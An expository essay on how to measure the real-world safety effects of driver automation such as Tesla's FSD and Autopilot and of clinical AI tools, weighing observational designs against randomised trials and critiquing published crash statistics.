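Access sometimes changes without a planned experiment. If a server fault disables a driving system for six hours, drivers lose it on easy and hard roads alike. An analyst can compare all crashes in those hours with crashes in the same hours of other weeks. But if 500,000 cars each drove 10 miles during the outage, and the rate was 0.5 major crashes per million miles, the analyst would expect only two or three major crashes. Some drivers might also postpone their trips, or drive worse because they are out of practice.

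A free month for every owner covers far more driving, but it starts for everyone on the same date, so a change in the weather or a holiday could explain any difference. Withdrawals have a worse problem, because companies and regulators tend to withdraw a feature after a run of crashes, and part of such a run is usually bad luck. Crashes would then fall after the withdrawal even if the feature had been harmless.

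### A study of the Dutch approval

Staggered approval solves the problem of a single approval date, because researchers can use the countries still waiting to see what else changed. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD on 10 April 2026 and says the approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. Other countries followed one at a time. *Italy Becomes the 12th European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD* (Herger, 2026) reports the twelfth approval in November.

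A difference-in-differences study would compare the change in Dutch insurance claims with the change in countries that had not approved the system, such as France and Germany. It would follow only Teslas that are able to run FSD and that people had insured before April, since approval may attract new buyers who drive differently. The numbers here are invented:

| Claims per 1,000 insured years | Before April 2026 | After April 2026 | Ratio |
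|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Teslas | 60 | 54 | 0.90 |
| Same models in countries without approval | 50 | 48 | 0.96 |

Dutch claims fell by 10%, but claims also fell by 4% where there was no new approval. Dividing 0.90 by 0.96 gives 0.94, so the approval reduced claims by about 6%. This estimate includes any harm from extra driving, because claims are measured per unit of insured time rather than per mile. If 30% of Dutch owners used the system, and the approval affected nobody else, their claims fell by about a fifth.

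The study assumes that without the approval, claims would have changed by the same proportion everywhere. The analyst can check whether claims moved together in earlier years, and whether Dutch claims for other new electric cars also dropped in April. If a software update brought both FSD and better emergency braking, their effects would be harder to separate, because both would reach the same cars on the same day.

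FSD itself also changed. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that in November the Dutch authority approved a lower cap on how far the software can exceed speed limits in Europe, so Dutch drivers had one version for nearly seven months and then a more cautious one. Such changes make countries that approved FSD early a risky comparison for those that approved it late. If the new cap reduced Dutch claims just as Italy gained access, FSD would look worse in Italy than it was. The analyst should compare each newly approving country only with countries that have not yet approved FSD.

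EU-wide approval could soon leave no member states without the system to compare against. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), member states may vote on it on 15 December. If 30,000 Dutch Teslas could run the system, they would produce about 1,200 claims between April and that date. Detecting a 6% reduction takes about 3,900 claims in each group, even before allowing for uncertainty in the earlier period. Pooling all twelve countries that have approved the system would help, but several did so only in the autumn, so a small benefit or harm would probably still go undetected.

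Laws against using phones while driving also took effect at different times in different places, so they give a sense of what to expect. Reagan (2022) notes that evaluations of these laws have found decreases, increases and no change in crashes. Many drivers ignored the bans, and police records identify distraction poorly. Whether a Dutch insurer could get a clearer answer depends largely on how many owners use FSD. The answer would also apply only to Europe, because RDW considers the European and American versions too different to compare.

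### Comparing drivers with themselves

When nobody outside the car varies access to the system, an analyst can still compare each driver with the same driver at another time, which removes stable differences between drivers, such as skill and eyesight. The best-known example in driving is *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (Redelmeier and Tibshirani, 1997). They used the phone bills of 699 Toronto drivers who had been in collisions that caused substantial damage but no injuries to check whether each driver had used the phone in the 10 minutes before the crash, and in the same 10 minutes of the previous day. Epidemiologists call this a case-crossover design.

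Before the crash, 170 drivers had used the phone, and 37 had used it the day before. Thirteen had used it both times. Drivers who behaved the same way in both periods can't show whether phones matter. Excluding them leaves 157 who had used the phone only before the crash and 24 who had used it only the day before. Dividing 157 by 24 gives a relative risk of 6.5.

But some people hadn't been driving in the earlier period, so they couldn't have phoned from the car. In a pilot survey, this was true of 35% of people, so Redelmeier and Tibshirani multiplied 6.5 by 0.65, which lowered the estimate to 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 6.5). Hands-free phones appeared no safer than hand-held ones.

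That correction has caused a long dispute. Young (2014), in *An Unbiased Estimate of the Relative Crash Risk of Cell Phone Conversation*, calculated that people made calls about seven times as often in the car as out of it. If they spent much of the earlier period out of the car, they would have made few calls then, and the comparison would exaggerate the danger. Young's corrections lower the Toronto estimate to 0.61, at which phoning appears to prevent crashes. In reply to an earlier version of the argument, defenders of the original method said that the researchers had already allowed for errors in drivers' memories.

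Redelmeier and Tibshirani had also repeated the analysis with 72 drivers who were confident they had driven in both periods, and estimated 7.0. This seems to count against Young, although these drivers were recalling an ordinary day more than a year earlier. With a correction this large, the estimate depends more on how much people drove the day before than on the phone records.

### Did drivers phone when driving was easy?

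Video shows who was driving, and in several naturalistic studies that used it, phone conversation appeared protective. In *Protective or Not?*, Carsten and Merat (2015) list odds ratios for hands-free conversation of 0.44 among truck drivers and 0.65 among truck and bus drivers. The lowest estimate, an odds ratio of 0.1 for car drivers talking on any kind of phone, is in the National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014).

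One explanation is that drivers call when the road is easy and hang up when it gets hard. Carsten and Merat accept that this happens, but argue that it can't explain a tenfold reduction. They are right about a reduction that large, since selective use alone produces a ratio of 0.1 only if some conditions are at least ten times as risky as others. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.7, and selective use could easily produce a ratio of 0.7. It would do so if hard conditions tripled the risk and made up 20% of driving on the phone but 50% of other driving. The researchers had matched the conditions they could see on video, so the selection would have to involve something finer, such as how the car ahead was moving.

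Conversation may also have real effects on risk. Someone who is talking can't easily text at the same time, and may look at the road more. But most of the outcomes were near-crashes, and the estimate of 0.1 covers only rear-end events. Carsten and Merat suspect that conversation reduces these minor events while increasing more serious collisions at junctions, where drivers have to notice and judge more. A company that counts hard braking instead of crashes could similarly miss an increase in serious collisions with automation.

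*Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) applied the case-crossover design to video and counted only actual crashes. It matched 566 crashes to 1,749 ordinary moments when the same driver was driving at a similar time and speed, in a similar type of place, and in similar weather and light. The odds ratio was 2.22 for texting (1.07 to 4.63) and 1.16 for hand-held conversation (0.50 to 2.70). An earlier analysis of data from the same project, without this matching, had found 6.1 and 2.2.

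If drivers mainly phoned in easy conditions, matching should have made phones look more dangerous. The estimated risk fell instead, which suggests that people who phone a lot are riskier drivers, although the two analyses also used different reference groups. Neither result shows whether conversation is dangerous, because the interval for its effect includes both a halving and more than a doubling of risk.

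In *Driving under the (cellular) influence*, Bhargava and Pathania (2013) used phone pricing as an outside influence on when drivers called. Many American phone plans made calls cheaper from 9 p.m., and drivers became 7.2% more likely to be on a call at that time. Driving conditions don't change suddenly at 9 p.m., so a jump in crashes then would suggest that phone use caused them. They found no such jump when they compared the data with an earlier period. Their results imply that phoning while driving multiplies crash risk by at most 3.0, which rules out a factor of 4.3.

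Phone companies created this encouragement study unintentionally, and it is a weak one. If drivers were on the phone 5% of the time before 9 p.m., a 7.2% increase would raise that to 5.4%. Even if phoning made a crash 4.3 times as likely, total crashes would rise by only 1.0%, or by 0.7% if it made a crash 3.0 times as likely. The design avoids the bias from drivers choosing easy moments to phone, but the change in crashes would be tiny and hard to detect.

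For automation, the case-crossover design would make a system with no effect on safety look protective if drivers tended not to use it in dangerous moments. Suppose drivers use such a system for half of their ordinary freeway driving, but for only a tenth of rare dangerous moments, such as merging through roadworks. Of 400 crashes, half happen in ordinary driving and half in dangerous moments, so the system is on in 100 + 20 = 120 of them. The analyst compares each crash with the same driver on the same freeway a day earlier, when the system was on half the time. In about 60 pairs, the system was on before the crash but off the day before, and in about 140 it was off before the crash but on the day before. The ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, even though each driver served as their own control.

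Using only earlier days also biases the estimate if people use the system more over time. The earlier days would then include less automation, which makes automation look more dangerous than it is. Using later days can also bias the estimate, because a crash may make the driver use automation less.

### How often emulations match trials

Observational drug studies give some idea of how much careful design can achieve without an instrument. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The team registered each protocol before analysing outcomes and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics.

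| | All 32 trials | 16 closely emulated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and emulation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

Matching on characteristics helped, raising the number of trials for which the estimate fell within the trial's confidence interval from 13 to 21. For LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after, close to the trial's 0.87. But for IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, the emulation made a helpful treatment look harmful, with an adjusted estimate of 1.13 compared with the trial's 0.85.

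These were favourable cases, because the team chose trials whose main confounders and outcomes appear in claims data. The team also sorted the emulations into close and less close ones after the fact. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a broader set of 106 pairs of trials and emulations, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest emulations. On average the emulations were hardly biased, but 17% differed from their trial by a factor of more than about 1.4. Nearly all the researchers already knew the trial's result, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol, so agreement may be worse when the result isn't known in advance.

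Agreement is probably lower for driver assistance. The review excluded behavioural interventions, and 93% of its pairs concerned drugs. A doctor typically starts a drug based on age, diagnoses and test results, much of which ends up in a database, and the patient then takes it for months. A driver reconsiders whether to use the assistance every few seconds, based on information that no insurer records. Most of the emulations also compared the drug with a similar active one, while manual driving is closer to no treatment.

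The timing of harm differs too. A driver often takes over because a crash already looks possible, whereas the early signs of a heart attack two years after a prescription usually didn't influence the prescription. The nearest medical equivalent may be treatment that starts in hospital, where a patient's condition can change by the hour. In an analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE described in the 2026 review, Heyard and colleagues found that emulations agreed less with trials of such treatment, although one reason is that claims data don't show when hospital treatment began.

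Nobody can calculate a similar agreement rate for driving automation without randomised trials to compare with. A company that ran even one encouragement study could check its usual observational estimate against the result. Researchers could do the same with trials of clinical AI.

### How large a trial would need to be

Redelmeier and Tibshirani estimated that about 1 person in 50 is in a collision in an average year, and that 10% of these people go to hospital and 1% die. These figures are old but good enough to estimate the size of a trial. The table gives the number of drivers each group would need in a one-year trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

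| Trial | Reduction in total harm | Any collision | Hospital stay | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System always on or always off | 50% | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Access or no access | 10% | 75,000 | 750,000 | 7.5 million |
| Offer or no offer, 40 points more uptake | 4% | 480,000 | 4.8 million | 48 million |

The system is equally good in all three rows, but owners use it for only part of their driving in the second, and only some accept the offer in the third. Halving the share who respond to an offer roughly quadruples the number of drivers needed. Most academic projects could not recruit enough drivers even for the first row. The naturalistic study that Owens and colleagues used followed 3,593 drivers for up to three years and recorded 120 severe crashes.

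A large manufacturer could do much better by randomising individual activations. In 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.21 major collisions per million highway miles in North America, and owners drove about 120 million highway miles a month with FSD. If the software blocked a random half of highway activations, and the manual rate applied to the miles then driven without FSD, Tesla could detect a halving of major collisions in about four months. Detecting it would take about eight months if the software blocked only one activation in ten. Detecting a 10% reduction would take nearly ten years even with half blocked, so such a trial could test Tesla's claims of large reductions but not small improvements.

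Redelmeier and Tibshirani thought that randomly assigning people to phone while driving would be very difficult and possibly unethical. Randomly refusing automation is easier to defend, because the driver then drives manually, as every driver already does. If FSD halves major collisions, refusing one activation in ten for eight months would lead to about 10 extra major collisions. The refusals would prevent some collisions if FSD increases them. Owners already drive more than a billion miles a year with FSD, and nobody has measured its effect well.

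Making people use automation when they do not want to is much harder to justify, because they may have good reasons to avoid it. Free offers fall between the two. They expose more people to a possible harm, but companies already make such offers to sell subscriptions, and choosing the recipients by lottery adds no risk.

A trial of refusals would still need safeguards. Drivers should agree to take part and know that the system may not start. The car should refuse only when the driver tries to turn the system on, signal the refusal unmistakably, and never turn the system off partway through a drive. The trial should exclude drivers who seem drowsy or unwell, because a refusal could be dangerous for them whatever its average effect. An independent committee should see the results as they arrive and be able to stop the trial. People in other cars and on foot can't give consent, so a regulator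 would have to weigh the risk on their behalf.

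## Clinical AI used at the clinician's discretion

Doctors also decide when to use AI, and their reasons can distort results just as drivers' reasons do. Unlike with driving, though, researchers have run randomised trials as well as observational studies for a few kinds of clinical AI.

### Choosing a viewer for each scan

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied breast cancer screening at 12 German sites. Two radiologists independently read each woman's scan. If either found it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests. The sites' AI software, Vara MG, tagged clearly unsuspicious scans as "normal" and prompted radiologists to look again if they judged a highly suspicious scan to be clear. Radiologists got this help only in Vara's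 own viewer, and chose for each scan whether to use that viewer or their usual one. In the study, known as PRAIM, a scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists submitted their report from Vara's viewer. By this definition, 260,739 women were screened with AI support and 201,079 without.

The "normal" tag appeared in the list of scans waiting to be read, so radiologists could see it before they chose a viewer. Some read all the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to the usual one for the rest. One reason was that enlarging all four images of a scan together helps with suspicious scans, and Vara's viewer couldn't do this for part of the study. Another was that conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same software. The researchers had not expected this habit, and changed their analysis plan after hearing about it in feedback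 sessions.

Like drivers, these radiologists used the AI more when the task was easy, but here the resulting bias made the AI look less useful than it was, rather than more useful. The study measured how many cancers radiologists found, and easy scans contain fewer cancers.

The software had assessed every scan, including those that both radiologists read without it. An analyst can therefore compare scans with the same tag:

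| | Scans with AI | Cancers found | Per 1,000 | Scans without AI | Cancers found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 154,891 | 20 | 0.13 | 107,164 | 25 | 0.23 |
| Not tagged | 105,848 | 1,659 | 15.7 | 93,915 | 1,177 | 12.5 |
| All | 260,739 | 1,679 | 6.4 | 201,079 | 1,202 | 6.0 |

At the detection rates seen without AI, radiologists would have found about 1,363 cancers in the AI group's scans. They found 1,679, which is 23% more. The unadjusted difference is only 8%.

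Eisemann and colleagues used overlap weighting to adjust for both the tag and the radiologists who had read the scan. Adjusting for the radiologists greatly changed the result for recalls. The middle row of the table shows the published totals standardised by tag alone.

| Adjustment | Cancers found with AI | Women recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% more | 16% more |
| Tag | 23% more | 28% more |
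| Tag and radiologists | 18% more (95% confidence interval 6% to 31%) | 3% fewer (7% fewer to 2% more) |

Adjusting only for the tag makes the AI appear to cause many unnecessary recalls. Most likely, the radiologists who used Vara's viewer most would have recalled more women anyway. Part of the change may also come from the weights, which give the most influence to radiologists who often used both viewers. Either way, a score for case difficulty doesn't correct for differences between the people who handle the cases.

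### What the tag leaves out

A radiologist might have opened an untagged scan in Vara's viewer, noticed a lump and moved to the usual viewer to enlarge it. That would have shifted a cancer into the unaided group, and adjusting for the tag would not have corrected it. The software's underlying score, which runs from 0 to 1, contains far more information than the tag, and published totals suggest that the extra detail matters. Among untagged scans, 3.7% of those in the AI group scored high enough to trigger the request for a second look, compared with 3.3% in the unaided group. These most suspicious scans were therefore about 12% more common among the AI group's untagged scans. This imbalance would exaggerate the benefit of AI unless the adjustment for radiologists evened it out.

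The researchers also ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The difference in detection shrank to 0.8%, which they took as a sign that no confounding remained. But the test relied on the same model assumptions, so it couldn't reveal selection that the model leaves out. Its confidence interval, from −9.9% to 11.6%, is also wide enough to be consistent with a substantial bias.

Vara's viewer provides better evidence because radiologists recorded their own judgement before the software asked them to look again, so each radiologist can be compared with themselves on the same scan. They changed their minds 1,077 times, and in 204 of those cases the woman turned out to have cancer. These made up 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. The researchers' claim that these cancers would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have caught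 some of them, and people may look less carefully when they know that a second check will follow.

The "normal" tag could have made radiologists less careful too. In the AI group they found 20 cancers among tagged scans, fewer than the 36 expected at the unaided rate. The shortfall could be partly chance, or radiologists who noticed something odd on a tagged scan may have switched viewers before submitting their report. Even if the tag caused them to miss 16 cancers, they found about 330 more than expected on the untagged scans.

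Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily reduce harm. After weighting, radiologists using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, and 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases never become dangerous, and treating them only does harm. Detection of invasive cancers rose 8%, with an interval from a 4% decrease to a 21% increase. The researchers need two to three more years of follow-up to learn whether the AI prevented any late diagnoses. Some of them worked for Vara, but they have published the data and code, so others can repeat the analysis.

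### A randomised trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial already has such follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (interval 9% to 51%).

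The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Symptoms usually lead to the diagnosis, whether or not anyone used AI on the earlier scan. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial still met its criterion for success, which was to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse, even though radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Showing that a 12% reduction is real would take about 580,000 women in each group, by the same approximation as before.

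Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.031). These percentages are the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. They rose mainly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by 1.4 too. Even at the optimistic end of the confidence interval, they fell by only about 0.6. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms until after the next screening, if ever. Finding a cancer years early can save a life, but these figures don't show how often that happened.

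MASAI and PRAIM both found more cancers with AI, but they differ too much for MASAI to test PRAIM's weighting. In MASAI, which ran in Sweden, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, while in PRAIM, which ran in Germany, two always did. The Swedish women were younger on average, and a quarter were under 47, whereas the German programme starts at 50. PRAIM's estimate applies to scans that radiologists might have read in either viewer, while MASAI's applies to everyone assigned to AI.

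MASAI is also too imprecise to test the weighting. PRAIM's weighted estimate of 18% and the 23% from adjusting for the tag alone are both well within its interval, and the unadjusted 8% is only just outside. A proper test would randomise the choice of viewer at some of PRAIM's sites and compare the result with the weighted estimate from the same sites.

### Confirming a sepsis alert

Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI, whereas clinicians using TREWS chose how to respond to its alerts. TREWS monitors hospital records and flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs treatment within hours. A clinician then confirms or dismisses the suspicion. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 flagged patients with sepsis at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment, patients whose alert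 a clinician had confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die than the others (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%). The absolute difference was 3.3 percentage points.

TREWS had flagged every patient in this comparison, so the result concerns the effect of responding promptly to an alert, not the effect of having TREWS. Measuring the effect of having TREWS would require a comparison with patients whose clinicians never saw an alert, because some clinicians would have recognised sepsis just as quickly without it.

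Prompt confirmation may also be a sign of other things that keep patients alive. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study, reports that clinicians at these hospitals assessed 89% of alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. So the patients without a prompt confirmation include some whose clinician looked at the alert and wrongly dismissed it. These would tend to be people with unusual symptoms, whose treatment would probably have started late even without TREWS. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives another possible reason: some patients had a smaller or overwhelmed care team. A nurse with no time to open an alert may also have no time to start antibiotics or notice that a patient is getting worse.

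Adams and colleagues adjusted for patients' symptoms on arrival and how ill they were. The sickest patients often get attention first, which would otherwise make prompt confirmation look dangerous. But hospital records contain little about how busy a ward was or how obvious the diagnosis seemed to the clinician.

Suppose prompt confirmation has no effect, and that among patients whose records show equally severe illness, 12% of those with obvious sepsis die and 22% of those with unclear symptoms. If 75% of the promptly confirmed patients are obvious cases, compared with 42% of the others, the death rates are 14.5% and 17.8%, which reproduces the whole 3.3-point gap. Selection would have to be strong to do this, and earlier treatment of sepsis does help, so some real benefit is plausible. Immortal time bias is also possible, because a patient who died before anyone opened the alert could not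 count as promptly confirmed, but few patients die that fast.

Later research has not settled the question. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care and found that only three had gone beyond accuracy to examine what happened to patients. One was the TREWS study, and another compared a hospital before and after it introduced an alert, a period in which other things may also have changed. The third, a randomised trial of a different alert in Thailand, found that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. This makes it more plausible that alerts speed up treatment, but it isn't evidence that TREWS reduces deaths by a fifth. Hospitals could randomise which wards see the alerts, although they can't sensibly randomise how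 quickly clinicians respond.

### Assigning access in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. In the first version, clinicians had to request this feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. Comparing those visits with the rest would have raised the same problem as in PRAIM, since clinicians may ask for help with their hardest cases. The second version checks every visit automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but don't have to follow it.

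*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced this version in early 2025, giving access to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The researchers compared 20,589 visits to clinicians with access and 18,990 visits to clinicians without it, whether or not the clinicians followed the advice. As in the encouragement designs described earlier, a clinician's reasons for accepting or ignoring an alert can't bias this comparison.

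A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. In the main period of the study, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that clinicians without access made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%.

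Random assignment makes it likely that Penda's programme caused this improvement, but the programme included more than software. In the first month, when clinicians got little encouragement, treatment errors were only 4% lower, and the difference was not statistically significant. Penda then coached clinicians to use the tool and told each clinician with access how they ranked on leaving red alerts unresolved. Coaching and ranking might improve clinicians' work even without AI, so a clinic that only installs the same software would probably see a smaller effect.

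The ratings also depend on what clinicians wrote down. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the AI and 490 without. A fuller note can make the same care look better, even to raters who don't know which group the visit came from. Two raters who judged the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When language models did the rating, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was larger, at about 20%, perhaps because they give better ratings to the kind of note that another language model prompts clinicians to write. OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

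### Silent scores

AI Consult also checked the notes of clinicians without access but didn't show them the results, so Penda could see which of their visits would have triggered an alert. Among clinicians with access, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those without. Clinicians with access seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. Comparing each clinician's visits with and without an alert would miss this benefit, because what they learned also improves the visits without one.

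This learning makes the silent alerts less useful as a measure of difficulty. In visits with at least one red alert for diagnosis, clinicians with access made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors, about twice the overall reduction. But access had changed which visits got a red alert. If clinicians had learned to avoid the simplest mistakes, their remaining red alerts would have come from harder visits than those of clinicians without access. PRAIM doesn't have this problem, because its software scored images that existed before any radiologist looked at them. A comparable score for primary care would use only the patient's age, symptoms and vital signs, recorded before the clinician makes any decisions.

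An AI run silently may also detect a danger without alerting anyone. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which AI Consult had silently produced several red alerts. According to the case review, following those alerts might have prevented the death. That is hard to know, because nearly half of all visits in this group started with a red alert. Still, anyone who collects silent scores should decide in advance which warnings are serious enough to pass on, and count those cases separately.

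### From fewer errors to healthier patients

The evidence that the AI improved patients' health is much weaker than the evidence that it reduced errors, though fewer errors should eventually mean healthier patients. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' reports may also reflect whether they got what they wanted. Those who, according to the raters, had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%).

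A second trial at Penda measured outcomes much better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinicians and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days, losing about 1% of those enrolled. The trial counted treatment as having failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The staff who phoned patients and the physicians who judged whether treatment had failed didn't know which group each patient was in.

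Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it, yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests lower odds of failure with the AI. The two results probably point in opposite directions because the AI and non-AI clinicians were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, a benefit would not show in the raw percentages. Such imbalances can easily arise by chance when only about a hundred clinicians are assigned. Randomising within each clinic, as Penda did in the first study, reduces them.

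The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a smaller effect. If the true reduction is 23%, as the odds ratio suggests, detecting it would take about 20,000 patients in each group, four times as many as the trial had. Hospital stays and deaths were rarer still, with 17 among patients without the AI and 14 among those with it, which is compatible with a large reduction or with nearly twice the odds. The trial did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes, in line with the first study. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit for patients within 14 days is probably modest.

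Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts that an expert panel reviewed, and ignored 23.2%, although the panel considered most of the advice sound. Comparing patients whose clinician followed an alert with those whose clinician ignored it would not reliably estimate the AI's full potential. It would repeat the problem with TREWS, because clinicians may follow alerts when the case is clear or they have time. Penda could hide a random share of the less urgent yellow alerts from clinicians who have access, and compare outcomes for those patients with outcomes for patients whose yellow alerts were shown. This would measure the effect of the alerts themselves, separately from the coaching and from what clinicians have already learned.

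## How companies have published their safety statistics

The Swedish and Kenyan trials reported how many patients were followed, what happened to them and how many were lost to follow-up. Carmakers usually publish much less, often just a multiple such as "7x fewer" crashes. Readers have to work out which driving the company compared, which crashes it counted and what it left out. Most of the examples here come from Tesla because it has published more crash rates for partial automation than other carmakers, and because a lawsuit and Tesla's later disclosures make it possible to check several of them.

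### The regulator's 40% reduction

In 2017, after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash, NHTSA reported that Teslas had 40% fewer airbag-deploying crashes per mile once they had Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The research firm Quality Control Systems asked for the underlying data. According to Hackaday, NHTSA refused because Tesla considered the data a trade secret, and the firm had to sue to get them, which took nearly two years.

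Tesla had given NHTSA odometer readings from before and after each car received Autosteer. For 13% of the cars the two readings matched, so the mileage at installation was known. These cars had 32 crashes in which an airbag deployed in the 42 million miles before installation, and 64 in the 52 million miles afterwards. The crash rate per mile therefore rose by about 60%, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 6% to 150%. Another 34% of the cars had Autosteer from the factory, and including them reduces the increase to 37%.

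For the remaining 53%, the mileage readings didn't show exactly when Autosteer was installed. If a car had no Autosteer at 20,000 miles but had it at 60,000, the installation could have happened anywhere in between. NHTSA used the earlier reading, which gave the lowest possible mileage before installation and therefore the highest possible calculated crash rate for that period. The error favoured Tesla, and NHTSA later withdrew the claim.

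The 60% increase isn't a reliable estimate either, because it comes from about an eighth of the cars, whose owners may not have been typical. Tesla never disclosed how many miles people drove with Autosteer on, so the data could show at most whether cars crashed more after getting the feature, not whether they crashed more while using it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had tweeted about the original finding but declined to comment on the reanalysis.

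### Quarterly reports and a changed comparison

Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports in October 2018. The first reported one crash or near miss per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.92 million miles without it, and compared these with a national figure of one crash per 492,000 miles. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla touts Autopilot’s safety record, though experts allege data shenanigans* lists objections that statisticians raised at the time. Drivers were supposed to use Autopilot mainly on limited-access highways, while the national figure covered all roads. Teslas were also newer than the average car, and their owners had higher incomes. These differences probably all made Autopilot look better.

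The reports gave no crash counts or mileages, so outsiders couldn't calculate a margin of error. They did, however, compare Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas that had active safety features, which is a much better comparator than the average American car. In January 2023, Tesla replaced it. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, used archived copies of Tesla's website to compare the old and new numbers. Averaging the quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021 gives:

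| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot | 27.6 | 27.0 |
| Crashes per 100 million miles in the comparison group | 48.7 (manual, with active safety features) | 71.3 ("not using Autopilot technology") |
| Apparent reduction with Autopilot | 43% | 62% |

Autopilot's own crash rate hardly changed. Its apparent benefit grew because the comparison group's crash rate went up by almost half.

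The new group combines manual driving with and without active safety features. Nearly all manual driving has at least one of these features running, since automatic emergency braking, for example, turns itself on at the start of every drive. The new group's crash rate should therefore have been close to the old rate for manual driving with the features. Instead, it is slightly higher than the old rate for manual driving without them, which was 69.7.

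In several quarters, the revised crash rate could not have been a weighted average of the rates Tesla first reported for the two old groups. For the third quarter of 2019, Tesla first reported 37.0 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 54.9 without, but the revised rate for both together was 64.1. Tesla explained that it had found events in which no restraint deployed, crashes it had counted twice, and invalid or duplicate mileage records. Removing crashes lowers a crash rate, so only the mileage corrections could have raised it. Those corrections would have had to remove a large share of manual miles while leaving Autopilot's rate almost unchanged.

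Tesla could not have counted driving as "with active safety features" only when every feature was running, an explanation Goodall considers, because one feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40 mph. Tesla may have used some other definition or left out data. Nobody outside the company can tell which, but the change favoured Tesla either way.

### Ten times safer, then seven

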